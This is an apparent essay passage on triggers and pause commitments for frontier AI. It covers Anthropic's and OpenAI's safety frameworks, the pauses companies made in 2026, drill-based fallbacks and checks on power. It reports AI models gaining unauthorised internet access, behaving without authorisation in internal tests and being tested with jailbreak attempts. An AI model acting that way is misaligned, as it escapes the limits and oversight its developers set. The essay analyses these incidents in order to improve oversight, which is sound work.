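Automatic payments can also fail. Malawi paid almost $5 million for drought insurance for the 2015–16 season. Millions of people then needed food aid, but the insurer's model showed too little damage for a payout, because it was based on a slower-maturing maize than farmers actually grew. The insurer corrected the model and agreed to pay about $8 million, but only in November 2016, months after Malawi had declared an emergency.

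### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to put the required safeguards in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the pledge as covering both development and deployment. The pledge had a threshold, a response and a release condition, but the company certified its own compliance and faced no fixed penalty for breaking it.

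The policy did change Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company activated stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop better filters against such misuse.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unconditional pledge. It explained that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended. Anthropic also thought that one company might not be able to provide the strongest safeguards alone, and that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development.

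These are serious reasons, though the last was foreseeable in 2023. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who asked his crew to tie him up because he knew he would later want to steer towards the Sirens, and it describes fairly well what the company gave up. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments.

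The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still requires delays in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, while its own precautions are weaker. The second is hard to establish even if every competitor is careful. With five such competitors and an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, Anthropic would have that evidence about all five only 33% of the time. The policy doesn't require a delay in a close race that includes one careless developer, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

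Deciding what counts as highly capable is also difficult. One test is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July, and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In METR's October assessment, even an evaluator working inside the company couldn't tell whether its benchmark scores were growing at least twice as fast as before.

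### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a stricter rule. If a model reaches the Critical level of cyber capability, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The rule sets no deadline for the decision and no penalty for ignoring it. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must judge that overall risk won't meaningfully increase, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

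On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Eleven days later, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 28 August, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release, which began two days later.

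The requirement to halt never visibly took effect, because OpenAI certified at the same time that Astra had crossed the threshold and that the company had done enough to continue. The rule may still have achieved much of its purpose. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development, and it initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. In tests where users tried to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse the remaining one in twelve or so, though other safeguards may catch some of them.

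But OpenAI chose the timing of both findings. It had also written in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. In late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported the release of another Critical model and still cited the April 2025 version. OpenAI offered this model to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users at half the price of its predecessor. Who does the assessing is also disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that the Financial Times said the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies.

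### Pauses that no threshold required

The companies' longest known stoppages in 2026 were discretionary. As far as outsiders can tell, none followed from a published threshold with a fixed response:

| Date | What the company did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back larger runs for longer | The Hugging Face attack |
| September 2026 | OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days | A research model got limited internet access |
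| September 2026 | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment |

These decisions show that companies can stop when they want to, even in a close race. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted his company's delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. At a rate of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, six weeks of progress is 1.6 points.

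A company that pauses voluntarily can also decide for itself when to resume. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted on 1 October after fixing flaws that its own agents had found. METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses in its internal system, and they said three weeks later that they had not verified the fixes. Commercial pressure may also grow. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after listing its shares, so it will have to justify any later delay to public investors.

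By December both companies were moving back towards rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It also confirms that GPT-6.1 Astra was among the models OpenAI had held back. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI can now stop its research models' output within 35 seconds of an order, so deciding to give the order is the slow part. Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026) reports that Anthropic has introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. The wait is short, but a fixed period is easy to check.

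Altman and Brockman have also proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passed each limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes the main proposed metric, perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, and the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

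### A trigger for failed drills

None of these AI triggers concerns reversibility directly. A trigger that did could use drills in a public service, such as a benefits agency that relies on AI to process claims. The obvious response to a failed drill would be to switch the AI off, but that would be a mistake, because the drill has just shown that the offices can't manage without it. The response should rebuild the manual backup:

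- **Measure:** the number of offices, out of 20 chosen by lottery each quarter, that fail an unannounced day without AI. An office fails if it can't process all urgent claims with an acceptable number of errors.
- **Threshold:** five failures in a quarter.
- **Certifier:** the national auditor, who draws the lottery, runs the drills and publishes the result within 14 days.
- **Response:** after one bad quarter, the agency stops cutting trained staff and starts retraining. After two in a row, it returns 20% of claims to manual processing.
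- **Deadline:** 30 days for the first step and six months for the return to manual work.
- **Release condition:** two consecutive quarters with no more than three failures.
- **Penalty for inaction:** the agency loses its authority to extend AI contracts, and claimants can ask a court to enforce the response.

The threshold needs two steps because of false alarms. If 10% of the agency's offices would fail, which might be tolerable, a sample of 20 will still include five or more failures about 4% of the time. Over five years of quarterly drills, the chance of at least one such false alarm is 59%, which is acceptable if it leads only to some extra training. The chance of two bad quarters in a row over the same period is only about 3%. If 40% of offices would fail, the chance of five or more failures is 95% in any given quarter and 90% in both of two consecutive quarters.

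The release condition is stricter than falling below the threshold, so that the agency doesn't keep starting and stopping the response. A service where 10% of offices would fail meets the condition at the first opportunity about 75% of the time, while one where 40% would fail almost never does.

This procedure delays the response. If the backup fails just after one round of drills, three months pass before the next round and three more before another round can confirm the failure. Certification then takes half a month and the return to manual work up to six months, for a total of about a year. An agency that is losing trained staff quickly would need monthly drills or a lower threshold. The penalty also has to fall on managers, because cutting the agency's budget would mostly punish claimants.

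### When the responder is the one gaining power

A benefits agency answers to a ministry, an auditor and courts. A trigger is much less useful against a head of government who controls those bodies, because the person who should respond is the one the warning is about. France and Germany's escape in 2003 was a mild version of this problem.

One approach is to give several bodies the power to respond independently. If each of five has a 30% chance of acting on a real warning, the chance that at least one acts is 83%. But if each also has a 5% chance of acting on a false one, the chance of at least one mistaken response is 23%. Each body should therefore have only limited powers, such as starting a lawsuit, withholding data or refusing a contract. These figures hold only if the government can't pressure all five at once.

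State governments can sometimes act when a national government won't. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California didn't need the federal government to agree that a threshold had been crossed. But a lawsuit is slow, and this one came after the harm.

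Foreign governments are harder for a ruler to capture, but they have their own interests. When Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia refused to accept his election defeat, West African states sent in troops in January 2017, and he left within days. In 2023 the same regional bloc gave the leaders of a coup in Niger one week to restore the president or face possible force, but it sent no troops when the deadline passed. Niger is far larger than the Gambia, and an invasion would have been very costly. The coup leaders may have guessed that this would deter the bloc.

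An expiry clause takes effect without anyone having to act. The holder of a power must win a vote to keep it past a fixed date, instead of opponents having to win a vote to end it. In 2001 Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act an expiry date. It later made 14 of them permanent, but the other two lapsed in March 2020 after several extensions. So expiry can work, though legislatures often renew powers they had described as temporary.

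An expiry date on a grant of power fails completely if the holder controls the renewal vote. The German Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. By 1937 the Reichstag contained no opposition, and it renewed the Act.

An expiry clause for AI would also work only if it were practical to stop using the system. Suppose a police force's authority to use an AI system lapses after two years. If the force can no longer work without the system, the legislature will renew the authority whatever the system has done. Making each renewal conditional on a successful drill without the system would help, because the force would have to preserve its fallback to keep using the system.

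### Rules or discretion

A strict rule gives people an incentive to stay just below the threshold. French firms face many extra duties once they have 50 employees, and far more of them have 49 than 50. A graduated response weakens that incentive. Under the capital buffer's formula, reducing the credit gap from 10 points to 9.9 lowers the suggested buffer by only 0.03 percentage points. AI companies could also use graduated responses, for instance by restricting more of a model's functions as its cyber scores rise.

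Strict rules also lock in their designers' mistakes, as happened in Malawi. Discretion lets officials correct those mistakes, but an official who wants to avoid a painful decision will ask for the same exception as one who has found an error in a model. A reasonable compromise is for the response to begin automatically unless a named official publicly cancels it, with reasons, before a deadline. Each cancellation should also expire so that it can't disable the rule permanently.

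How automatic a response should be depends mainly on how much harm a false alarm would do. Since warnings of rare events are usually wrong, automatic responses should mostly do little harm and be easy to undo, such as an audit, a repeated drill or a freeze on handing more decisions to AI. Breaking up a company or shutting down a national system by mistake could itself be irreversible, so for these responses the rule could set a date by which a legislature or court must decide, without fixing the decision in advance.
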